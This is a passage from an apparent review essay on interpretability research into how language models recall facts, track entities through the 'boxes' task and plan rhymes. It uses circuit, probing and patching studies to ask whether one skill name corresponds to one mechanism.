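The evidence on factual recall gives a different picture. By 2024, researchers had found that early MLP layers look up many facts about a subject as soon as the model has read its name, before the prompt says which fact it needs. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined how the model then selects one. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, with short prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

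- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and favour facts about it, such as Italy or Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and favour many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and make both kinds of contribution.
- MLP layers also favour many countries, without preferring the right one.

"Italy" gets the highest logit because both the subject and the relation raise it. In an invented example with the prompt "The river in Paris is the", the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Seine" and "Louvre", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Seine" and "Thames". If the three words started level, "Seine" would end up 2 ahead of each of the others, although neither group of heads alone would have put it ahead of both.

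Some subject heads contribute to the output even when the fact they supply is irrelevant to the prompt. For example, after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promotes "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues suggest that adding up several simple contributions may be easier for a model than carrying out a longer chain of steps.

Comparing "Seine" with "Thames" in the couplet would miss the relation heads, because they would support both rivers about equally. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the circuit for sentences about Mary and John, which explains why the model chooses one name over the other but not why it produces a name at all.

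The researchers describe the four mechanisms as distinct and independent, but most of the mechanisms could not recall the fact alone, so by the standard applied to Claude's two addition pathways, they are parts of one mechanism. The boundaries between them also depend partly on definitions. For example, a head counts as a subject head if it draws more than ten times as much support for the right answer from the subject as from the relation. The researchers wrote a small set of prompts by hand and accepted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most likely tokens, so the four categories may not cover recall in general.

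Later research suggests that models differ in how they recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen models, the early attention layers contribute more than the MLP layers at the last token of the subject. A single model may also recall a fact through several overlapping routes, as *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) claims in its title. If so, removing one route will often do little damage, as in the cases of self-repair.

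Even a single fact can involve more than one mechanism. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", a problem known as the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The circuit they found starts from representations of A and retrieves B, so training that strengthens it does not improve retrieval of A from B. Their evidence for this explanation is indirect, but if they are right, "knowing that Paris is on the Seine" covers two mechanisms, one for retrieving the river from the city and another for retrieving the city from the river.

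### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

The Dallas prompt gives clearer evidence of alternative mechanisms, because Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step route through Texas and a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

Several interventions support the two-step route. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but had little effect on the features that favour naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing those capital-naming features made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The swap from Texas to California, which changed the answer to "Sacramento", used features found in a matching prompt about Oakland. Similar swaps with places other than US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit the rest of the circuit less well.

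None of this measures how much each route normally contributes. The California swap shows that the two-step route can determine the answer when researchers intervene on it strongly enough, but it doesn't show that the route would have produced "Austin" without the shortcut. The balance presumably also varies between prompts. Dallas and Austin probably appear together many times in a model's training data, but a small Texan town may never appear with the state capital, and in that case the model would have to go through Texas.

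If either route can produce the answer, one name covers two mechanisms even on a single prompt. This matters when checking a model's reasoning because the two routes give the same answer for Dallas but could give different answers if the model learned that a state had moved its capital. The two-step route could apply the change to every city in the state, while a memorised association might still give the old answer.

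### How often one circuit is enough

Examples like these show that one skill name can cover more than one mechanism, but not how often this happens. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on another variant of the same task. Both circuits worked on both variants in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

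All nine pairs of sequence-completion variants transferred in both directions. Three of the five addition pairs did too, and the other two transferred in only one direction. Most of the failures came from tasks about people's names and about which object is in which box. The assumption that a skill has a single mechanism is therefore much better for some skills than for others. It holds fairly well for addition, although those figures come from a single model and very few pairs.

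A one-way transfer is harder to interpret because the circuit that works on both variants may contain all of the other circuit or only overlap with it. We can't tell which from the share of connections they have in common. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, on a scale where 1 means identical.

The evidence counts against a general rule that one skill name picks out one mechanism, but it supports a limited form of transfer. The feature for 6 + 9 works in sums, tables and citations, but it can add two numbers only in combination with other features. The parts that a model reuses may therefore be smaller than the skills that researchers name. Researchers may be able to study such a part in a simple prompt and find it again in free text. However, this is a problem for the ambitious version of the sub-skill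 strategy, because a complete explanation of how a model answers one addition prompt may not explain how it adds in other contexts.

### Reporting a skill with several mechanisms

When a study finds several mechanisms, it should say whether they work together or could replace one another. Researchers can test this by removing them separately and then together. The following accuracies are invented:

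| | Both present | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that need each other | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Alternative routes | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.65 |

In the first row, losing either part ruins the skill, as expected for the size and the last digit of a sum. In the second, one route is nearly always enough. Accuracy is a better measure than logits here because the test is whether the skill survives. But a backup route may become active only after the main one is removed, so the result shows what each route can do rather than what it normally does.

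An average does not show whether every prompt uses both routes or some prompts use one and some the other, so a study should also report how each route's contribution varies across prompts. One way to find groups of prompts that use the same route is to sort the prompts before looking for circuits, as Rai and colleagues propose. The study should then test each group's circuit on the other groups and publish all the results, including failures.

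The name of the skill should also be no broader than the evidence. "Adding two numbers below 100 in a plain sum" is clumsier than "addition", but it describes what the researchers tested. If they later find the same mechanism in dates or word problems, they can widen the description. They should state which part of the task they left out, such as how the model detected that a sum was needed.

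## Entity tracking and what simple tests leave out

In the couplet's test of entity tracking, a model has to say what Ana threw away, and it can answer "key" by finding the object in the first line. To keep characters consistent in a longer story, it would also have to track what changes. Once the key is in the river, Ana can't unlock a door with it, and if a diver finds it, the diver has it. Entity tracking is also a good test of the transfer premise, because researchers first worked out how models handle a simple version of the skill and then checked how much of that explanation applied to a fuller version.

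### The boxes task

Most of this research uses a task from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). The model reads a text that describes what is in each of seven boxes, then lists operations that add objects, remove them or move them between boxes. The model then has to say what a box contains. Suppose the ring starts in Box 1, and the text continues "Put the coin into Box 1. Remove the ring from Box 1. Box 1 contains the". The right answer is "coin".

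The task requires binding, which is connecting each object with its box in the opening description, and tracking, which is working out what each box contains after the operations. A question about a box that no operation has touched needs only binding. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, used up to twelve operations and scored such questions separately, because a model can answer them by copying from the description.

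### How models bind an object to a box

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied binding alone. Their prompts had seven boxes and no operations, as in "The key is in Box F, the ring is in Box Q, … Box F contains the". They used path patching, which changes only the information that one component passes to another, and found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. The heads form four groups:

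1. Structure readers, at the first "F", collect information from the clause about that box.
2. Position detectors, at the second "F", look back to the first one and pick up the position of the right object.
3. Position transmitters, at the final "the", carry this position forward.
4. Value fetchers, also at the final "the", use the position to attend to "key" and copy it to the output.

The circuit alone answered 66% of the prompts correctly, as did the full model. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%.

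The two middle groups pass on a position in the list rather than the name of the box or the object. The researchers showed this by copying activations between prompts with entirely different objects and labels. If the first prompt asked about the third box in its list, the model named the third object in the second prompt after the copying. The researchers could not establish what the structure readers pass on.

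Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a related mechanism in simple stories. Two characters each change the state of an object, perhaps without the other noticing, and the model must answer a question about what one of them believes. The model represents characters, objects and states with ordering IDs, which mark their place in the sequence, and stores the IDs that belong together at the word for the state. In a lookback, a later token carries a copy of information stored at an earlier token, and the model uses the match to find the earlier token and retrieve other information from it. One lookback retrieves the ordering ID of the right state, and a second uses that ID to retrieve the word for the state. If one character can see the other, a further lookback updates the observer's beliefs.

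### Three mechanisms for binding

Position works well as a guide to two or three items but poorly in a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models also use two other mechanisms. Their method is easiest to follow with an invented pair of texts:

- Text 1: "Ana has the key, Ben has the ring, Carl has the coin, Dora has the map. Dora has the"
- Text 2: "Ben has the key, Ana has the coin, Carl has the ring, Dora has the map. Ana has the"

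The researchers copy the activations at the last word of text 2 into text 1, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what those activations contain:

| Mechanism | Information from text 2 | Answer in text 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second person in the list | "ring" |
| Lexical | Ana | "key" |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "coin" | "coin" |

All three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In a list of 20 groups, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others were objects from neighbouring groups.

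The mixture also depends on what the question asks for. A model reads "Ana" before "key", so its activations at "Ana" can't contain anything about the key. It therefore relies mainly on the reflexive mechanism to say who has the key, and mainly on the lexical one to say what Ana has. So even binding, a small part of entity tracking, does not fit the unity assumption very well.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the object in group *i*:

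*Y*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>pos</sub> *N*(*i*; *i*<sub>P</sub>, σ²) + *w*<sub>lex</sub>[*i* = *i*<sub>L</sub>] + *w*<sub>ref</sub>[*i* = *i*<sub>R</sub>].

*i*<sub>P</sub>, *i*<sub>L</sub> and *i*<sub>R</sub> are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. *N* is a bell curve centred on *i*<sub>P</sub>, and its width σ depends on the place in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support one object. Their weights also vary with place. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. Predictions from exact position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the objects as equally likely. These figures compare probabilities averaged over many texts, and only among the listed objects, so the formula does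 not predict individual answers this well.

The researchers then put filler sentences between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. The mixture was fairly stable at first, but in texts of about 10,000 tokens the lexical mechanism was weaker, and the model had almost no usable positional information about the first half of the list, except for the first group. These texts are closer to ordinary prose, but the researchers deliberately used filler that contained nothing to track.

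### What happens when the contents change

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reintroduces the operations. It studies Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, and most of its detailed results come from CodeLlama.

A model could do the full task by keeping a record of all seven boxes and updating it after every operation. If it did, its activations at the end of the text should show where every object is. The researchers trained two sets of probes on the activations at the final "the", each set containing one probe for each of 100 possible objects. The global probes predicted which box the object was in, if any, while the local probes predicted only whether it was in the box the question was about. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes' accuracy stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 by chance. The local probes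 reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 by chance.

The local probes were less reliable than that figure suggests, because most of the objects were not in the box in question. The probes identified 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct. Similar probes did far worse at the box labels within the operations, where a running record of a single box's contents should appear. There they identified 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they placed there were correct.

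The model also did not work through the operations one by one in successive layers. If it had, probes should have found a box's earlier states in earlier layers and its final state in later ones, but both were easiest to read in roughly the same layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information from the whole text in parallel once it reaches the question. The probes alone can't prove this, since the model might keep a running record in a form that a linear probe can't read.

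The mechanism for putting an object into a box was much like the one for binding. Using path patching, the researchers found the same four groups of heads. The value fetchers and position transmitters partly overlapped with those for the opening description, but the position detectors and structure readers were mostly different heads. The researchers then replaced one group at a time in each circuit with its counterpart from the other. This worked best for the structure readers, even though the two circuits had few of these heads in common. Both circuits also used similar directions in the activations to pass on position. Comparing only the lists of heads would therefore have underestimated how much of the mechanism carried over.

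These circuits explain only the first object in the model's answer. On problems with one "put" operation, CodeLlama's first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but it gave the full contents only about 19% of the time. It tended to list only the original objects or only the added ones.

### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Removal is harder to study, because the model succeeds by not naming something. Tang and colleagues compared each object's logit with and without a sentence that removed an object from a box. The sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's logit much less, so that object fell in the ranking. Surprisingly, the removed object also fell, though by less, when the question was about a box other than the one it was removed from.

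The researchers then trained probes to tell whether an object was in a given box, had left it or had never been there. In the removal sentence, the probes could do this at both the object's name and the box's label. Erasing the information at the object's name made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box's label did not, so the model was not using the information at the label. Instead, it used something like a tag that marks the object as removed without specifying a box.

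This shortcut doesn't cause errors in the standard boxes task. Each object exists only once, so an object that has left one box is not in any other unless the text moves it there. When an object is moved, the model combines the two operations. It tags the object as removed and links it to the destination box.

The tag is probably not the whole mechanism. The removed object fell further in the ranking when the question was about the box it had been in, which suggests some box-specific suppression. The researchers also tested whether the removal sentence passes on a position, as binding does, but patching it changed the answer as expected in only about 15% of cases, so it is still unclear how the tag reaches the answer.

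### Failures that the tag predicts

If removal applies everywhere, it should cause errors when an object should be missing from one box but present in another. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 problems for each of three situations that the original task leaves out. They counted how often the model wrongly omitted the object, then tried to fix those errors by erasing the tag in a single layer. The repair figures are for the layer that worked best.

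| Situation | CodeLlama-13B failed | Llama-3.1-70B failed | Failures repaired (13B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66%, 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73%, 74% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24%, 50% |

The problem with the two pills provides the clearest evidence, because the right answer is obvious, yet both models often failed, and erasing the tag repaired nearly three quarters of the failures. The hat problem is more ambiguous, because a reader might reasonably think that the writer had named the wrong box and the hat was gone.

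The peach problem gives the account little support. Llama almost never failed it, so it must have some way to override or avoid the tag, and its 50% repair rate comes from only a few failures. CodeLlama often failed, but Box 0 already contained another object, and the model tends to leave out either the original contents or the addition even when nothing has been removed. Tang and colleagues instead attribute the low repair rate to the model's need to put the two operations in the right order, which erasing a tag can't help with.

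Still, this is a good example of using a mechanism to predict something new about behaviour. The standard test did not indicate that a model might lose track of one pill because someone removed another. The researchers looked for this error only because of what they had found inside the model.

### When two boxes swap their contents

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, studied a different change. Each prompt listed three boxes with one object each, described a swap of the contents of two boxes, and ended with a question about what was in one of them. They tested four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

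A model could rewrite both boxes' contents as soon as it reads the swap. Alternatively, it could keep the original bindings and redirect the question when it has to answer. For a swap of boxes *i* and *j*, a question about box *k* would then go to

ρ(*k*) = *j* if *k* = *i*; *i* if *k* = *j*; and *k* otherwise.

If Box R starts with a rabbit and Box S with a sock, the answer to a question about R after the swap is the sock, which was originally in S.

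The evidence favours redirection. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the answer, without passing through the label of its new box. Patching activations at the answer position also had a stronger effect than patching them at the full stop after the swap. A circuit of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads.

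One group of heads seems to do the redirecting. The researchers copied only these heads' attention pattern from a prompt whose answer was the first object in its list. This raised the logit of the first object in the receiving prompt by 6.79. When they instead copied the pattern from a prompt with the same arrangement but a different object, that object's logit rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore select a position and carry little information about the object there. The details differed between model families, so this is better evidence for a shared strategy than for an identical circuit.

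Oh and Demberg say their results agree with those of Tang and colleagues, and on the main point they do. Both studies found that models do most of the computation when they reach the question and do not maintain a full record of the boxes. The agreement is more convincing because one study relied mainly on probes for this conclusion and the other on patching. Oh and Demberg add that some information about the swap is present before the question, but not an updated list of contents.

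They did not test removal, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the global tag. The sentence "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" names no object, so it has no object word to carry the "removed" tags that Tang and colleagues' account would predict if a swap worked as two moves. This may be why the two studies found such different mechanisms for changes that look similar.

### What the binding circuit could predict

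The simple task was a useful starting point for both later studies. Tang and colleagues looked for the four groups of heads that Prakash and colleagues had described and found counterparts for "put". Oh and Demberg used the same groups to help interpret their circuit, although they selected the heads independently. In both studies, the model still retrieved an object from where the text first mentioned it, and still used position or a similar identifier to help find it.

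Further work on the binding circuit could not have shown how models handle removal, because none of the prompts used to study it involved removing an object. A model with that circuit could handle removal by tagging the object, marking the box as empty or weakening the link between them, and its results on the binding task would be the same in all three cases. The transfer premise therefore held fairly well for putting an object into a box but failed for taking one out.

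More problems of the same kind would not have helped either, because even the full boxes task, with thousands of removals, could not distinguish a global tag from a correct local one. A test can distinguish between possible mechanisms only in situations where they produce different answers, and researchers may not know what those situations are until they have looked inside the model.

### A key that changes hands

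A story can easily create such a situation. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a key, and a thief takes Ana's. If the story continues "Ben walks home, reaches into his pocket and finds the", then "key" would be a sensible next word. If the removal tag also operates in stories, the theft from Ana should make the model less likely to write "key", even though Ben still has his.

A researcher could test this with a minimal pair. Ana also has a ring, and the thief takes either her key or her ring. In both versions Ben still has his key and a coin, so the score is the logit of "key" minus the logit of "coin" after "finds the". If the model tracks each character's possessions separately, what the thief took should make little difference to the score. If the score is lower when he took Ana's key, and erasing the tag at the word "key" in the theft sentence restores the score, the mechanism from the boxes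 task has transferred. A control sentence in which the thief only looks at Ana's key would show whether mentioning a key also lowers the score.

The more common case is a single key that Ben takes from Ana. If this works like a move between boxes, the tag lowers the logit of "key" for both characters, and a new link to Ben raises it for him. Whether the model predicts "key" for Ben depends on which effect is stronger. A test that covers only who had the key at the start would miss both effects.

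Ordinary prose is also less explicit than the boxes task. A novelist might write "he took it from her", which names neither the object nor the characters. The tag would have to attach to "it", or the model would need another method, as it apparently does for swaps. Ana might also hand over the key and get it back two pages later, or Ben might only think he has it. The lookback study covers beliefs, but in very short stories with two characters and two objects.

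### Tests in narrative

None of these studies traced the mechanisms in free narrative. Oh and Demberg list naturalistic stories among the things still to test. Drożdż and Heilbron do too in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (August 2026), where they measured only behaviour.

The researchers generated short narratives from templates, in which a character tidies her room and moves up to four objects between places such as a drawer and a bag. People answered 75.3% of questions correctly when they had to supply the location and 79.3% when they chose between two continuations. For the second kind of question, the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the right and wrong continuations. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and was already at human level with 410 million.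 Replacing familiar objects with invented words or unlikely things, such as a volcano in a drawer, changed models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points.

Kim and Schuster concluded that training on text alone does not bring out entity tracking, and later research found it mainly in much larger models trained on a lot of code. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that models may need this size and code training because the boxes task has a program-like format. If they are right, the format makes the task too hard, even though the task also leaves out important situations.

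But their narratives make the task easier. In every example they print, the right answer is the destination in the last sentence that names the object, so a model could find that sentence and copy the location without tracking any changes. Objects are also never removed without a stated destination, and no two objects in a story share a name, so a model with a global removal tag could do very well.

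In all of these experiments, the model also answers a question about a text that someone else wrote. When the model writes its own story, its output determines when the key is mentioned again. Completing a sentence such as "Ben reached into his pocket and took out the" is much like answering a question in the boxes task, but the model doesn't have to write that sentence. The story may stay consistent because the key never comes up again, so a count of contradictions would not show whether the model had kept track of it.

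## Rhyme and whether models plan a line ahead

Rhyme experiments are closer to creative writing than the entity-tracking experiments, because a researcher can give a model the first line of a couplet and let it write the second. Any mechanism that explains how the model reaches its rhyme therefore operates while the model is composing text, as the transfer premise requires.

The second line has to rhyme and make sense. A model that improvises writes the line word by word and chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end. In the couplet about Ana, it might get as far as "she threw it in the Seine" and then add "for me" because it still needs a rhyme for "key". A model that plans could have chosen "sea" before starting the line, and then written a line set at the coast.

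Researchers distinguish two kinds of planning. In forward planning, the model internally represents a later word before reaching it, and this representation causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it does both. In their example, a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would be the natural next word whatever the capital was, so the representation probably did nothing to produce "is".

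Both definitions are causal, so a probe alone can't show that a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen note that a probe could predict the later outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though such a model does no planning.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

The best-known evidence of planning in verse comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the features that contributed to it. They found that at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". They had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning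 both supporting "rabbit" only at the last moment.

The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each position in turn, and the last word changed only when they did it at the line break.

The middle of the line also depended on the planned word. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison.

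In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new line rhymes with "light", but in both the model fitted the earlier words to the injected one.

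The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their transcoder may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan. The 70% figure shows that the model can write towards a word it has been given, but it doesn't measure how often the model chooses one in advance. The model and the transcoder are proprietary, so other researchers have had to look for the same mechanism in open models.

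### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen began with a much smaller test. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and to choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about a word it has not yet written. They tested Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, which Claude 4 Sonnet generated and the researchers checked by hand. Of these, 105 required "an".

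All the models usually got "a" right, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never chose "an". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently got "an" right. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that made "an" more likely.

To test whether these planning features mattered, the researchers set them to zero in sentences the model had completed correctly and multiplied them by five in sentences it had got wrong. Zeroing the features made the right article less likely and amplifying them made it much more likely, but almost only in sentences that needed "an". The models presumably write "a" by default and need the planned word mainly to override that default. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help. Amplifying the planning features also worked in the models with 4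 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that these models had an early form of the same mechanism.

Planning features, such as one for "accountant", must work partly through other features rather than only by directly raising the logit of "an". Their effects became much weaker when the researchers held all the other features fixed. The results were similar on a second task, in which the model had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". The model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but it is less likely to treat "is 1" that way. On a third task, choosing between "el" and "la" in Spanish, the researchers found few planning features, and changing them had little effect.

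In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same ability in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models questions that suggested one noun, such as "elephant", and steered them towards another, such as "whale". In every model, steering shifted the balance between "an" and "a" towards the article that fits the new noun.

They also gave Gemma 3 27B a version of the counting task that asked how many keys are left after four of seven are lost. Steering towards "1" made the model write "is" 93% of the time and the wrong number, "1", 58% of the time. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. The effect was unusually strong in this example. Across the whole set, steering changed the number in fewer than one case in ten.

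In all these tasks, the planned word comes directly after the word it influences, whereas Claude's planned word, "rabbit", influenced a word three places earlier, and the plan was in place before the line began.

### Where the rhyme comes from

Maar and colleagues also steered the same 23 models from one rhyme to another. They used ten groups of rhyming words, with 105 first lines for each. For any two groups, the steering vector was

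*s* = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the original rhyme).

They added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. At the last word, steering redirected the rhyme in all the models, though less well in the two that rhymed worst. At the line break, steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

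Successful steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so the activations there carry its sound whether or not the model plans. Steering them is like changing the word in the prompt. A model that does not plan ahead could still attend to the first line when it needs a rhyme and pick up the new sound. An effect at the line break is more informative, because a line break has no sound of its own and the model must have moved the information there.

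Hanna and Ameisen's graphs suggest that Qwen-3 does look back. They had the 32-billion-parameter model write 985 first lines, to avoid couplets the models had memorised. The 14-billion-parameter model then rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted, as in "craze" and "page".

One of its couplets was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought features for the sound of "stayed" into the second. Those features eventually produced "laid". Similarly, in the boxes task, models did most of the computation only when they reached the question.

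In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui tested separately whether a model has information about the rhyme at the line break and whether it uses that information. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the last word of the second line much better from the line break than from the first word after it. In general text, by contrast, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

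For the second question, they patched activations between minimal pairs such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and "She felt a sudden sense of fear,". The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt when they patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
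| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the line break redirected no more than 7% of the rhymes in any of the other ten models. Most models therefore encoded information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there. A study that relied on probes would have reported plans in models that apparently have none.

Ma and Rui then patched one layer at a time in Gemma-3 27B. The last word mattered in the early layers, but at around layer 30 its influence dropped sharply and the line break's rose. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 did most of this transfer. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, and patching the three that attended most strongly to the last word did almost nothing. Patching all five redirected 46% of the rhymes, or 57% in a stricter test that passed on only information from the last word. Ranking heads by their individual effects would therefore have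 missed this mechanism. These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, and patching the whole line break at the best layer had a success rate of 40% to 90%, depending on the pair.

Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues prevented it from attending to either the last word or the line break alone, but not when they blocked both. The model seems able to use either position to produce the rhyme, at least when the other is unavailable.

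### Small models and the line break

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested how far the Claude result extends to models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The study splits the result into three claims: an intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there. Only the first is compatible with improvisation, so the evidence of planning comes from the other two.

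Jacopin tried seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using poems that stopped just before a rhyming word. In each combination, adding a feature for a different word had an effect at only one position, which matches the first claim. But that position was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh. The new word became likely enough to change what the model wrote in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Random features also had their greatest effect at the last token, though a much smaller one, so the position mainly shows where an intervention has the most direct influence on the next word. Jacopin found no support for the second and third claims.

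These prompts left the model almost nothing to plan, so Jacopin also stopped the prompt at the line break and let the models write the whole line. Injecting "around" there made it the first word in 703 of 720 lines by Gemma 2 2B, but had no clear effect on the rhyme. One of those lines, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymes with "about" in the line before.

The same experiment exposed a weakness in scoring rhyme automatically. A line can start with the injected word, such as "around", and count towards the injected rhyme group because it repeats that word at the end. With steering, the number of lines in this group rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but after excluding lines in which the injected word appeared before the end, it fell from 20 to 4. Jacopin chose this exclusion after seeing the data, but none of the six ways of counting gave convincing evidence that steering had redirected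 the rhyme.

Poor features could still explain these failures, so the last experiment did not use features. Jacopin took the activations at the line break in a poem whose previous line ended on a different rhyme and patched them into Gemma 2 2B at every layer. The model switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. A difference this small could easily be chance (*p* = 0.12), and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the rhyme, but the model did not use it, as in most of Ma and Rui's models.

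Jacopin describes the result as a boundary condition, not a refutation. The models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku is thought to be, and the patching experiment covers only one of them. Jacopin also searched for features differently. Lindsey and colleagues traced a finished rhyme back to the features that led to it, whereas Jacopin looked for features that directly raise the logits of rhyming words. This method favours features that act just before the word appears. The features Jacopin tried to suppress were inactive at the position where steering worked, so the experiments never removed an active plan.

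Ma and Rui's results suggest that the choice of features matters. They redirected 59% of the rhymes in a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters by replacing the whole activation at the last word of the first line. Jacopin injected features at the equivalent word in a Llama model of the same size and found no effect. The two studies used different poems and scores, but one likely reason for the different results is that the injected features do not match how the model stores a rhyme it has read.

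### Whether the line prepares for its rhyme

A model could choose a rhyme early and still write the rest of the line without regard to it. To test whether the chosen rhyme affects the words before it, Hanna and Ameisen intervened at the end of the first line, weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then switched to the new rhyme up to 40% of the time, and earlier words in the line changed too.

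To test whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original line and from the steered one, then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the words had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from the steered line, but it reached it equally often from both. Without steering, the model finished the steered lines with the original rhyme almost 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward but show little sign of planning backward.

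Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion, calling implicit planning universal and saying that it is present from 1 billion parameters. They took second lines that the models had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", which followed a line ending in "brick". They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. If the remaining words were already leading to a rhyme with "brick", the model should choose one more often than chance, even without seeing "brick". All 23 models did. In most of them, lines written while the model was steered toward a different rhyme led to that rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

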